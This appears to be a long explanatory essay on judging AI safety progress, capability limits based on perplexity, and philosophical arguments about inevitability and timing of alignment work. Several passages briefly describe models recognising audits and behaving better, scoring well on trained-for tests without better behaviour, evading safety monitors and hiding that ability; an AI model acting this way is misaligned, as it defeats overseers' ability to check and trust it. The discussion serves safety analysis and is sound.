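They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The score was a weighted average, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical.

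MT-Bench, a common test of alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 79% with capability. Chatbot Arena, another such test, had 62%. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation with each other of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. On this evidence, a company could raise its alignment scores by training a larger model with the usual methods and then announce an advance in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

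The improvement can be real despite their result. A model that gives fewer wrong medical answers because it knows more medicine is safer for patients. But people who worry about misaligned superintelligence expect the danger to come from highly capable systems, so a score that rises automatically with capability gives them little reassurance. Ren and colleagues add that a benchmark with a low correlation with capability isn't necessarily good, since it might measure something unimportant.

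Their method also can't show whether safety or capability is improving faster, because it uses only rankings. Suppose four models, each twice as capable as the last, misbehave in 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% and 9.7% of tests. The correlation between capability and safety is 100%, even though safety has barely improved. The correlation would also be 100% if the models misbehaved in 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of tests.

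Later work found that a safety score can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour. The models' scores on that test improved, but their behaviour in separate audits did not.

Here are some candidates for a measure of safety progress.

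| Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Scores on safety benchmarks | They may rise with capability alone, or because developers trained on similar cases |
| Behaviour in audits that developers keep apart from training | A model may recognise the audit and behave better than usual |
| Share of planted sabotage attempts that a monitor catches | Real attempts may differ from planted ones |
| Share of hidden flaws that investigators find | They know the total only if somebody planted the flaws |
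| Harmful incidents in ordinary use | Few incidents may mean that models are safe, or that they can't yet do much harm |

The audits and monitoring tests seem the most useful, because developers can repeat them on each new model. But even perfect measurements would not show how much safety is enough. A monitor that catches 99% of sabotage attempts may be adequate for a system that can delete a few files but far from adequate for one that could take over a power grid. The same monitor may also catch a smaller share of attempts as models get better at evading it. The standard that safety researchers have to reach keeps rising, which is another reason nobody can simply plot safety against capability and see which is ahead.

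### Years and researcher-years

Soares pointed out in 2022 that some safety research has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on what people learned from the one before. Ten researchers can test ten variations of a known method at once, but work that builds on a new insight has to wait until someone has it. So even if we had a good scale for measuring the remaining safety work, we couldn't divide that work by the number of researchers to get a completion date.

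Suppose adequate safety methods require eight years of sequential work, followed by 200 researcher-years of work that people can divide among themselves. The total time in years is

8 + 200/*n*, where *n* is the number of researchers available for the divisible part

The safety work takes 18 years with 20 researchers, nine with 200, and just over eight with 2,000. If dangerous capability arrives in year 10, a team of 20 finishes too late and a team of 200 finishes in time, but adding another 1,800 researchers saves less than a year.

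Soares used this distinction to criticise research that advances safety and capability together. Suppose the 200 researchers publish a result that saves 100 researcher-years of safety work but also brings dangerous capability forward from year 10 to year 8. The result halves the divisible work, which is a large saving in effort, but it shortens their schedule by only six months. They now finish at year 8.5, half a year after dangerous capability arrives, instead of at year 9, a year before it.

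His warning depends on how much of the work is sequential, which people disagree about. Those who expect alignment to come from one deep theory will think the work is mostly sequential, while those who expect it to come from testing and repairing many systems will think it is less so and worry more about getting access to the right systems.

Some safety research can't start until advanced systems exist. Kutasov and colleagues could use older models to study how alignment training spreads from one situation to another, but testing whether their results hold for a more capable model requires building that model or getting access to it. Speeding up research that has to wait for such a model therefore takes different measures from speeding up research that can be done on older ones.

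| Type of safety work | What more researchers achieve | What slower AI progress achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, on theory or today's systems | Little | Extra years in which to do it |
| Divisible, on today's systems | A lot, until they run out of separate tasks | Extra years, though hiring may be cheaper |
| Research that needs more advanced systems | Little until they have access | Extra time only if the slowdown comes after those systems exist |

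A company can therefore help by giving outside researchers early access to a new model, even without delaying the next one. For the same reason, stopping all progress today would be a poor way to complete research that needs next year's models, although it would leave more time for other research.

### Whether AI speeds up safety research as much

AI is already speeding up capability research, and it could do the same for safety research. Whether safety methods come first depends on how much it speeds up each. In the worked example, if capability research goes twice as fast, safety research has to go more than 2.8 times as fast for the methods to come first.

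AI could shorten even the sequential part. If AI systems did all the thinking in the eight-year sequence four times as fast as people, it would take two years. But if people had to spend four of those eight years checking results, the total would fall only to five years, because human checking wouldn't speed up.

Evidence on how well AI can do safety research is mixed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers planted a hidden flaw in a model and asked an AI agent to find the cause of the model's strange behaviour. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, but the rate rose to 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many agents working in parallel. So AI is a natural fit for safety work that can be divided among many agents. However, the researchers already knew the right answer, unlike people auditing a real model.

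The results are worse on tasks that need judgement. In METR's November update, models tried to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Both tasks resemble work that safety researchers have to do, such as designing a test for a danger that no one has seen before, or deciding whether an argument that a system is safe is sound.

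One likely cause is that developers train the models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and less well where success is hard to define or slow to appear.

Capability research also needs judgement, as Epoch's test of inventing a training technique showed. But a capability researcher with poor judgement can let AI try a thousand ideas and keep the one that scores highest. If a safety researcher does that, the highest-scoring idea may be the one that best exploits flaws in the safety test. The mistake can then go unnoticed until the model has an opportunity to do harm, whereas a bad capability idea usually produces a noticeably weak model.

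AI probably speeds up capability research more than safety research at present. METR has studied how much it speeds up capability research at Anthropic, but there is no similar estimate for safety research. The gap depends partly on companies' choices. A company that gave safety researchers most of its AI labour and computing power could narrow or even reverse it, at least for work whose results people know how to check.

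Alignment research has made progress. Besides training models on cases like those in their test of fictional ethical dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing such dilemmas. That model's own misbehaviour in the test fell to about zero, even though advising someone else is very different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training models on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why also helped. If alignment training generalises to new situations in this way, researchers won't have to anticipate every situation in which a model might misbehave, and much of the remaining work could be unnecessary.

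These experiments, however, used older models and fictional dilemmas rather than real chances to seize power. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that the most advanced AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. Developers may be getting better at giving models good goals while losing some of their ability to check whether they have succeeded. The loss would outweigh the gain, because a company that can't check can't know whether its improved methods are good enough.

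### Making capability wait for safeguards

If people can't tell whether safety methods will be ready in time, they could agree not to build more capable systems until the methods are ready. In the example, this would delay the dangerous system from year 10 to year 14, and nobody would have to predict either date. This is the strictest form of differential technological development. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that over 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement calling for an international effort to develop the tools for managing the speed of AI development.

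Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a version of this in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI systems do. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared because cautious companies will otherwise fall behind.

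To say where a limit is, the companies need a measure of capability. Altman and Brockman favour one that OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. *Perplexity* measures how well it does this on text it has not seen:

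perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next

If the model gives the right word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, which is equivalent to choosing between four equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call *pretraining loss*. In this example, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

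Perplexity has advantages as a measure. It has no set of questions for models to run out of, and it changes smoothly. It is also better than a limit on computing power alone, which would miss the improvements companies make when they find ways to train an equally good model with less computing. Perplexity would reflect any better predictions that result. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article published on 4 December that also made Anthropic's own loss figures public.

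But Kaplan thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and has produced much of the recent progress. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, Kaplan compares several OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal score of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

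OpenAI's figures illustrate the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. People who relied on perplexity would have seen little progress while AI learned to reason through hard problems step by step. Perplexity improved a great deal from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, so a limit would have more effect now.

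Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a fixed limit (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

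Halving the pace of capability progress might be enough for safety methods to arrive before the danger. In the worked example, they do so if progress slows to less than 71% of its normal pace. At 52%, the danger would arrive in year 19, long after the methods, but at 75% it would arrive a few months into year 13, before they were ready. So even if we knew both original dates, we couldn't be sure the limit would work. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, and if they could no longer improve pretraining, they would presumably put more effort into everything else.

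Kaplan expects this reaction and thinks it would be dangerous as well as a loophole. He believes reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of misalignment than pretraining. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with rewards, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on pretraining alone could slow capability progress but make each new system harder to align.

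Kaplan thinks companies could also cheat by making their loss figures look worse, which they could do easily and without making their models any weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

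Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their figures, because they break text into pieces in different ways and train on different data, which changes the score. Mowshowitz therefore suggests starting with changes between successive models from the same company. OpenAI's results might also reflect a growing emphasis on code in training, because OpenAI measured perplexity on code. Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference for models with public weights.

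Even a perfectly accurate perplexity score wouldn't show which level is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. A limit just below today's best score would at least prevent surprises from better pretraining. But to set a limit further ahead, people would again have to predict which dangerous capabilities a model at that level would have.

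Kaplan proposes tracking other measures alongside loss, including overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking overall capability would show progress that isn't reflected in loss. A measure of evasion would be particularly useful because it compares capability with safety directly, by testing a company's models against its own monitors. If new models evade the monitors more often than old ones did, the company's safeguards are falling behind, whatever its scores for capability or safety. The result could still be wrong if a model hid its ability to evade the monitors.

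The proposals are much vaguer about what counts as adequate safeguards. Pachocki suggests that companies stay below each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a certain milestone, but there is no agreed way to measure that ability. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. If each company judges its own safeguards, a company in a hurry can pass any capability limit by deciding that its existing safeguards are good enough.

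## Judging whether action can change an outcome called inevitable

Limits on AI are worth negotiating only if they can change what happens, and people who call an outcome inevitable often mean that nothing can change it. If a disaster has at least a 99% chance of happening whatever anyone does, effort can lower that chance by at most one percentage point. If a good outcome is equally certain, no one needs to work for it. So the more inevitable an outcome is, the less anyone can gain by trying to bring it about or prevent it.

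People who can't prevent an outcome may still gain something by acting if its date, manner or consequences remain open. Every patient dies eventually, but doctors are useful because they affect when people die and how well they live until then. Someone who thinks superintelligence is bound to arrive can likewise try to influence when it arrives, who controls it and whether it is aligned.

Many gloomy forecasts are also less fatalistic than they sound, because they include a guess about what people will do. Suppose a forecaster thinks disaster is 99% likely if governments and companies barely try to align superintelligence, and 59% likely if they try hard. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that they will barely try, her overall forecast is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59%, or 95%, even though she believes that trying hard would lower the risk by 40 percentage points. It is worth asking how much effort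 a forecast assumes before giving up because of it.

### The idle argument

An argument from ancient Greece concludes that effort is always pointless. Cicero, in *De Fato* (*On Fate*), written in 44 BC, sets it out roughly like this:

1. Either you are fated to recover from your illness or you are fated not to.
2. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
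4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Philosophers called this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Cicero notes that it works equally well without fate, if it starts instead from the premise that "you will recover" has been either true or false for all eternity. People who say "either we'll solve alignment or we won't" start from the same kind of premise.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He distinguished between simple and complex facts. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, and this is a simple fact, he will die that day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, nobody can add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", because fathering a child involves doing so. Similarly, Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Chrysippus's reply to the patient is that he may be fated to call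 the doctor, and to recover because he does.

Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, argued that if earlier causes fix everything, then nothing is in our power, including whether we call the doctor. Since he thought that some things plainly are in our power, he concluded that not everything is fated. This is a serious objection to Stoic views of freedom, but it doesn't make the idle argument sound, because a doctor can cure a patient even if earlier causes made the patient call.

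In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), the philosopher Michael Dummett recalls that the same argument was very popular during the wartime bombing of London. People reasoned that a bomb was either going to kill them or it wasn't. If it was, their precautions would fail, and if it wasn't, they didn't need any, so there was no point in going to the shelter.

Dummett traces the mistake to the word "if". Suppose you go to the shelter and survive. In a loose sense, "if you take no precautions, you will not be killed" is true simply because you will not be killed. But in that sense, "if you take no precautions, you will be killed" can also be true, because you do take precautions and so the condition is never met. We therefore can't conclude from the first sentence that the shelter made no difference. In a stricter sense, the first sentence is about what would have happened had you stayed in bed,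 and we can't learn that from your survival in the shelter.

Dummett also points out that nobody can consistently predict that an event will not happen and believe that they can bring it about. A researcher who is certain that alignment will fail, but thinks their own project could make it succeed, has to give up one of those beliefs, and the certainty is usually easier to give up.

### Whether alignment will be solved anyway

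The optimist's version of the idle argument is that we will solve alignment in time, so nobody needs to worry about it. Chrysippus's reply applies here because people (or AI systems that people direct) have to develop alignment methods. In the earlier example, the forecast was that 200 researchers would finish their safety work in year 9, one year before dangerous capability arrived. If all 200 were so reassured by this forecast that they left for other jobs, the forecast would be false.

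A more careful optimist might say that enough other people will do the work, and this can be true. If one of the 200 leaves and nobody replaces them, the work finishes less than two days later than it would have. If there is a 10% chance that the dangerous system arrives during that year, spread evenly over it, the chance that it arrives during the delay is about one in 2,000. That is negligible for most purposes, but it is a large effect for one person's career if being late means human extinction.

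Yudkowsky predicted in 2022 that people would hardly try to solve alignment. If that is why we won't solve it in time, his prediction is a reason to try harder, and it doesn't support the pessimist's argument that there is no point in trying.

A pessimist may instead believe that the problem is too difficult for anyone to solve in the time available, even with enormous effort. Chrysippus's reply doesn't answer this view, because calling a doctor is pointless if doctors can't treat the disease. The way to find out whether they can is to study the disease. Someone who concludes that alignment is too difficult has a reason to stop working on alignment methods, but also a reason to work on delaying the dangerous system.

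Superintelligence likewise can't arrive unless somebody builds it, so its arrival is not a simple fact like the day of Socrates's death. But only Laius could father Oedipus, whereas many companies and governments might be able to build superintelligence. Any one of them can therefore say that its own choice makes no difference.

### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* examines this excuse. His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover observes that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or a guard at a Nazi gas chamber, since someone could always be found for those jobs too. Most people would not accept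 it from them, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the excuse if you judge actions by their consequences.

Glover first separates making *no* difference from making a small one. To show that small harms count, he imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate. The next week they feel some scruples, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Each plate holds 100 beans, so the villagers still go hungry, though no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone. Glover uses what he calls the principle of divisibility to conclude that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

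The principle applies to a lot of work on AI. Suppose 1,000 equally productive researchers bring a dangerous system one year closer. On average, each brings it about nine hours closer, a real effect but one too small for any of them to notice.

Replacement makes the difference even smaller. If one researcher resigns and the company takes three months to hire someone 90% as productive, the company loses about a third of one person's work in the first year, which delays the system by about three hours. A whole company can make more difference, but perhaps not much more. If the leading company is six months ahead and stops, the system arrives about six months later, provided its rivals continue at the same pace. The rivals could speed up if they hire the company's staff, or slow down if they had been copying its work.

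The argument can show that one actor's refusal changes little. It does not establish that collective restraint is impossible or that nobody is to blame for taking part, though people often use it to support both conclusions.

#### Why collective restraint may still be possible

If one bandit stays at home, another may take his place, but if all the potential bandits stay at home, the villagers can eat their lunch. The ethicist Shelly Kagan (2011) describes the general pattern, in which the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet it seems to make no difference what any one of them does. This pattern does not imply that they could not all stop.

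Since one developer may be enough to build superintelligence, one developer's decision to stop matters only if all the others stop too. If there are five developers and each independently has an even chance of stopping, the other four all stop only one time in 16. With ten developers, the other nine all stop one time in 512.

But developers could coordinate, with each promising to stop if all the others do. A company that makes this promise doesn't risk falling behind alone, and one that refuses keeps the agreement from taking effect, so each company's choice matters a great deal. Such an agreement might well fail, because it would need inspectors to catch cheats and some way of dealing with new developers. But without one, even well-meaning companies might keep going because they gain nothing by stopping alone. That is a reason to try to arrange an agreement.

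In his reply to the Mechanize essay, Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, grants that humanity is not very good at acting together at present but thinks this ability can change. A civilisation that could act deliberately could choose among technologies instead of building whatever competition rewards. He describes a race between people building tools for coordination and people building technology that makes human labour worthless.

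A sceptic can fairly object that such a civilisation might take centuries to develop, which would be too late if the dangerous systems are only years or decades away. Kulveit's reply depends on which comes first. Progress would be much too slow if coordination had to improve on every subject at once. But countries have sometimes coordinated on a single subject within a few years, as they did in banning blinding laser weapons, although superintelligence would be a much harder case.

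#### Whether taking part is blameless

Even if only consequences matter, the argument that "someone else will do it" leaves most of them out. Glover lists several that the weapons scientist should consider. If he refuses the job, he can look for more useful research, which the person who takes his place might never have done. A refusal on principle may also make the work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, whereas a rejected applicant who wanted the job will only complain about the shortage of posts. Refusing also lets him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

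Some effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. A small political party that wins more votes looks more likely to succeed, and so attracts more voters. If a few respected researchers refuse to work on a dangerous project, others may find it easier to refuse. It's hard to predict when a spiral will start or how far it will go.

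A scientist might also accept the job planning to do it slowly, so that the weapons arrive later than if an enthusiast had been hired. Glover warns that this takes constant deception, which is hard to confine to one part of a person's life. A safety researcher who joins a reckless AI company to make it more careful is in a better position, because they can be open about what they are doing. They still have to ask whether they are slowing the company down or helping it attract staff and customers.

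Glover accepts that these considerations will not always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might not make the world worse by taking the job. If so, Glover is inclined to think that taking it isn't wrong.

Many people disagree with Glover on this point. He quotes the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that an ordinary brave person can refuse to take part in a lie, even if the lie comes into the world and rules it without that person's help. Glover objects that people who follow this principle may avoid doing wrong themselves while leaving others worse off. This happens when a careful engineer leaves a dangerous project with a clear conscience and a careless one takes over. He suspects that we admire people like Solzhenitsyn for their honesty and courage, and wrongly infer that whatever they do must be right.

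Fairness is another reason not to take part. Glover thinks fairness matters when a shirker makes others work harder, as when someone stops helping to push a car uphill, but not when someone skips a vote that his side will win anyway. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, replies that people who care about fairness think unfairness is bad even when it puts no extra burden on anyone. On that view, a company that races ahead while benefiting from the safety created by its rivals' restraint does wrong even if it causes no accident.

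So a developer who says "someone else will build it" needs at least two more premises before claiming to be blameless: that the side effects of taking part add up to no harm, and that only consequences matter. The first is hard to establish, and philosophers have long disputed the second.

### Arriving sooner and arriving somewhere else

Even when people can affect an outcome, they may only change when it happens. How much that matters depends on what would have happened otherwise, and for how long.

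In *On progress and prosperity* (2014), Christiano says he often heard academics, engineers and philanthropists argue that technological, economic and social progress has made people's lives much better, so anyone who contributes to it now is probably doing a great deal of good. In *How useful is "Progress"?* (2013), he had already raised the main difficulty with this argument, that faster progress gets us to the same place sooner without changing where we are going.

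If people's lives improve until they reach some limit and then stay at that level, speeding everything up by a year means they skip one year at today's standard and gain one at the highest standard. That benefit is the same size whether civilisation lasts 10,000 years or a billion. Raising the limit itself would make every later year better. The philosopher Nick Beckstead focused on this kind of effect in his 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, arguing that what matters most is how our actions affect the general path our descendants follow over millions of years or more.

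In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) compares the two effects on a cosmic scale. With very advanced technology, a huge number of people could live happy lives around the stars within our reach, and each year of delay means that an enormous number of those lives never happen. He still concludes that people who want to maximise total happiness should focus on maximising the chance of reaching that future at all, rather than on developing technology as fast as possible.

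Simple arithmetic shows why. If a good future would last a billion years, a one-year delay loses about a billionth of it. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of it. (An online encyclopedia entry on the idea, also called *Astronomical waste*, notes that later writers often use the phrase for the cost of never getting there, though Bostrom's paper is about the cost of delay.)

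This reasoning gives people who might live in the distant future the same weight as people alive today. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will put far more weight on the date, since many of them would die during a long delay. The reasoning also assumes that a good future, once reached, is likely to last, which Thorstad doubts.

#### Ord's problem about the end

Ord found a further problem with the case for faster progress. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by Forethought, he considers the effect of permanently moving everything that drives the quality of life, including technology, the economy and moral norms, one year ahead of schedule. Life would be better in every later year, so most people would expect the change to be good, but Ord points out that the result depends on whether humanity's eventual end would also come earlier.

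The table illustrates this with a civilisation whose quality of life rises by one point each period. In the second and third rows, everything moves one period ahead.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal progress | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Faster, and the end stays where it was | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Faster, and the end comes one period sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | None | 14 |

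If the end has a fixed date, perhaps because an asteroid is on its way, people swap a period at quality 1 for one at quality 6 by skipping ahead in progress. But if progress itself brings the end, for instance through an invention that soon kills everyone, they lose the first period and gain nothing. Ord compares this to an album whose songs keep getting better. Someone who skips an early track reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

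The end might also move by less than progress does. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, measures the value of the future as the area under a graph of its value over time, and the value of changing it as the area between the old and new curves. If advancing progress by one year brings the end forward by *f* years, the change in area is roughly

(1 − *f*) × quality of life at the end − quality of life now

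If life at the end would be five times as good as it is now, faster progress is beneficial overall if each year of advancement brings the end forward by less than about nine and a half months (*f* below 0.8).

Ord takes no position on which kind of end is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He argues that even a detailed history of how much progress has improved people's lives can't settle whether faster progress is good, because it doesn't show how humanity will end. He thinks economists have overlooked this because their models often let progress continue forever. In such a model, people can keep bringing forward the next year's benefits without ever having to make up for it, which he compares to a Ponzi scheme.

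Faster progress could postpone the end if it protected people from natural disasters sooner. Ord doubts that this helps much, since the natural risk of extinction is small and technology seems to have created larger risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of rising spending on safety is a more promising reply, because faster growth in that model can reduce the total risk, including the risk from technology.

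If superintelligence ends humanity, advancing all of civilisation by a year also brings extinction forward by a year. But hardly any real policy advances everything equally. A company that speeds up AI alone gives everyone else less time to prepare, while a breakthrough in alignment gives people a better chance of being ready. These actions affect what happens as well as when. Ord suggests a broader form of differential technological development, which might favour moral and institutional progress over technology. He adds that if speeding up everything would be harmful overall, but speeding up certain parts would be good, then speeding up the remaining parts must be even more harmful than speeding up everything.

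### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, provide a way to estimate how much an action adds to the future. It concerns some feature of the world, such as a law or a custom, and breaks the value added into three factors:

- **Significance** is the average value per year during the extra years in which the feature exists because of the action.
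- **Persistence** is how many years the feature lasts in total if someone takes the action.
- **Contingency** is the share of those years that would not have happened without the action.

Multiplying the three factors gives the value added. Contingency measures how far the feature was from being inevitable. If contingency is 0, the feature would have existed for just as long anyway, and if it is 1, the feature would never have existed without the action.

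Imagine a campaign for a worldwide rule that people must always be able to switch off any AI system. Governments adopt the rule this year, and it adds 5 units of value each year it lasts. The table shows how much the campaign achieves, depending on how long the rule lasts and what would have happened without the campaign.

| Without the campaign | Rule lasts 1,000 years | Rule lasts 10,000 years |
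|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt the rule ten years later, and it ends on the same date | 5 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 50 | 5 × 10,000 × 0.001 = 50 |
| Nobody ever adopts the rule | 5 × 1,000 × 1 = 5,000 | 5 × 10,000 × 1 = 50,000 |

In the first row, the campaign only makes the rule take effect earlier. Its value stays at 50 however long the rule lasts, because contingency falls by the same factor as persistence rises. In the second row, the campaign changes which future comes about, and its value grows with every year the rule lasts.

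The campaigners would not know which row they were in. Suppose they see a 90% chance that governments would adopt the rule ten years later anyway, and a 10% chance that by then people would depend so heavily on AI that nobody could adopt it. If the rule lasts 1,000 years, the campaign adds an expected 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 years, or 109 years, worth 545 units. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the 10% case. An outcome that is 90% likely to happen anyway can therefore still be well worth working for, if the loss in the other 10% of cases would be permanent.

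MacAskill and colleagues warn that when the factors are uncertain, averaging each one separately and multiplying the averages usually gives the wrong answer. They recommend using expected values and expected durations, as this calculation does. They also say that the framework makes most sense when an action mainly extends how long a feature exists, and works badly when the action only makes the feature better or worse without changing how long it lasts.

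This is often true of superintelligence. If it will arrive in the same year and last equally long whether or not anyone works on alignment, the contingency of "superintelligence exists" is zero, and the formula makes alignment work look worthless. One remedy is using a second version of the framework, which defines contingency as the share of the feature's total value that depends on the action. Another is choosing a more specific feature, such as "superintelligence exists and does what people intend", which could have a contingency close to 1 even if superintelligence is inevitable.

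## Judging whether the work has to start now

Someone can accept that alignment work might change how superintelligence turns out and still want to put it off. Before postponing a piece of preparation, people can ask four questions about it, in this order:

1. Is its *lead time*, meaning how long it takes from its start until it is usable, longer than the time available?
2. Will the opportunity to do it disappear?
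3. Will people know more, or have better tools, if they wait?
4. Will enough other people do it anyway?

There is more reason to start now if the work has a long lead time or the opportunities to do it are closing, and more reason to wait or do something else if we will know more later or plenty of other people are already working on it.

### The asteroid comparison

The AI researcher Andrew Ng has compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the right time to worry depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Governments would start an emergency project at once, because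 they couldn't know in advance how long it would take.

Russell's case for starting at once depends mostly on that last reason, that nobody knows how long a defence would take to build. If engineers were certain they could build one in eight years, they could safely spend the next few decades on other things. Nobody knows how long alignment would take either.

The comparison is less helpful in other ways. Astronomers would know the date of the collision, and engineers would know the size and path of the asteroid they had to deflect. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or how it will work. The uncertain date is a further reason to start early, since superintelligence might arrive sooner than we expect. But there is also a reason to hesitate, because without knowing how the system will work, we might solve the wrong problem.

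Russell also thinks Ng chose a poor comparison, since nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He says a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

### What a five-year wait costs

Suppose a piece of preparation takes eight years, and the dangerous capability has a 30% chance of arriving within five years, a 40% chance of arriving between years 5 and 15, and a 30% chance of arriving later. For simplicity, we can spread the chances evenly within each period, which gives 6 percentage points a year for the first five years and 4 a year for the next ten.

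If people start now, they finish in year 8. The chance that the capability has arrived by then is 30% plus 4 percentage points for each of three years, or 42%, so they have a 58% chance of finishing in time. If they start in five years, they finish in year 13, and their chance falls by 20 percentage points, to 38%.

The table repeats the calculation for other lead times. It spreads the last 30% evenly over years 15 to 45.

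| Lead time | Chance of being in time, starting now | Chance, starting in five years | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 94% | 66% | 28 points |
| 3 years | 82% | 58% | 24 points |
| 8 years | 58% | 38% | 20 points |
| 12 years | 42% | 28% | 14 points |
| 20 years | 25% | 20% | 5 points |

Waiting raises the chance of being too late by the probability that the capability arrives between the two finishing dates. In this example, the increase is smaller when the lead time is longer, because with a 20-year lead time people will probably be too late even if they start today.

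Another advantage of short jobs, however, is that nobody has to choose their starting date in advance. If a clear warning comes two years before the capability, people who need one year can wait for the warning and still finish in time, but people who need eight years would finish six years late. Long jobs therefore have to begin before anyone can be sure they are necessary.

In the table, preparation also counts as useless until it is complete. That is roughly true of an unsigned treaty, but half-finished research can still be useful. When it is, starting now gains more than the table shows. In the 30% of cases where the capability arrives within five years, an eight-year plan can't be completed in time, so being ready for those cases also requires a shorter plan.

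### Opportunities that close

The deadline for acting sometimes comes long before the danger. If a conference in year 3 will settle the rules on a weapon for decades, people who want to influence those rules have three years to do so, even if nobody can build the weapon until year 20.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several examples in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expected countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years. Political leaders and chief executives usually serve for years at a time, so well before superintelligence exists, voters and boards may have to choose who will be in charge of it. AI researchers can influence companies by refusing to work for reckless ones, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

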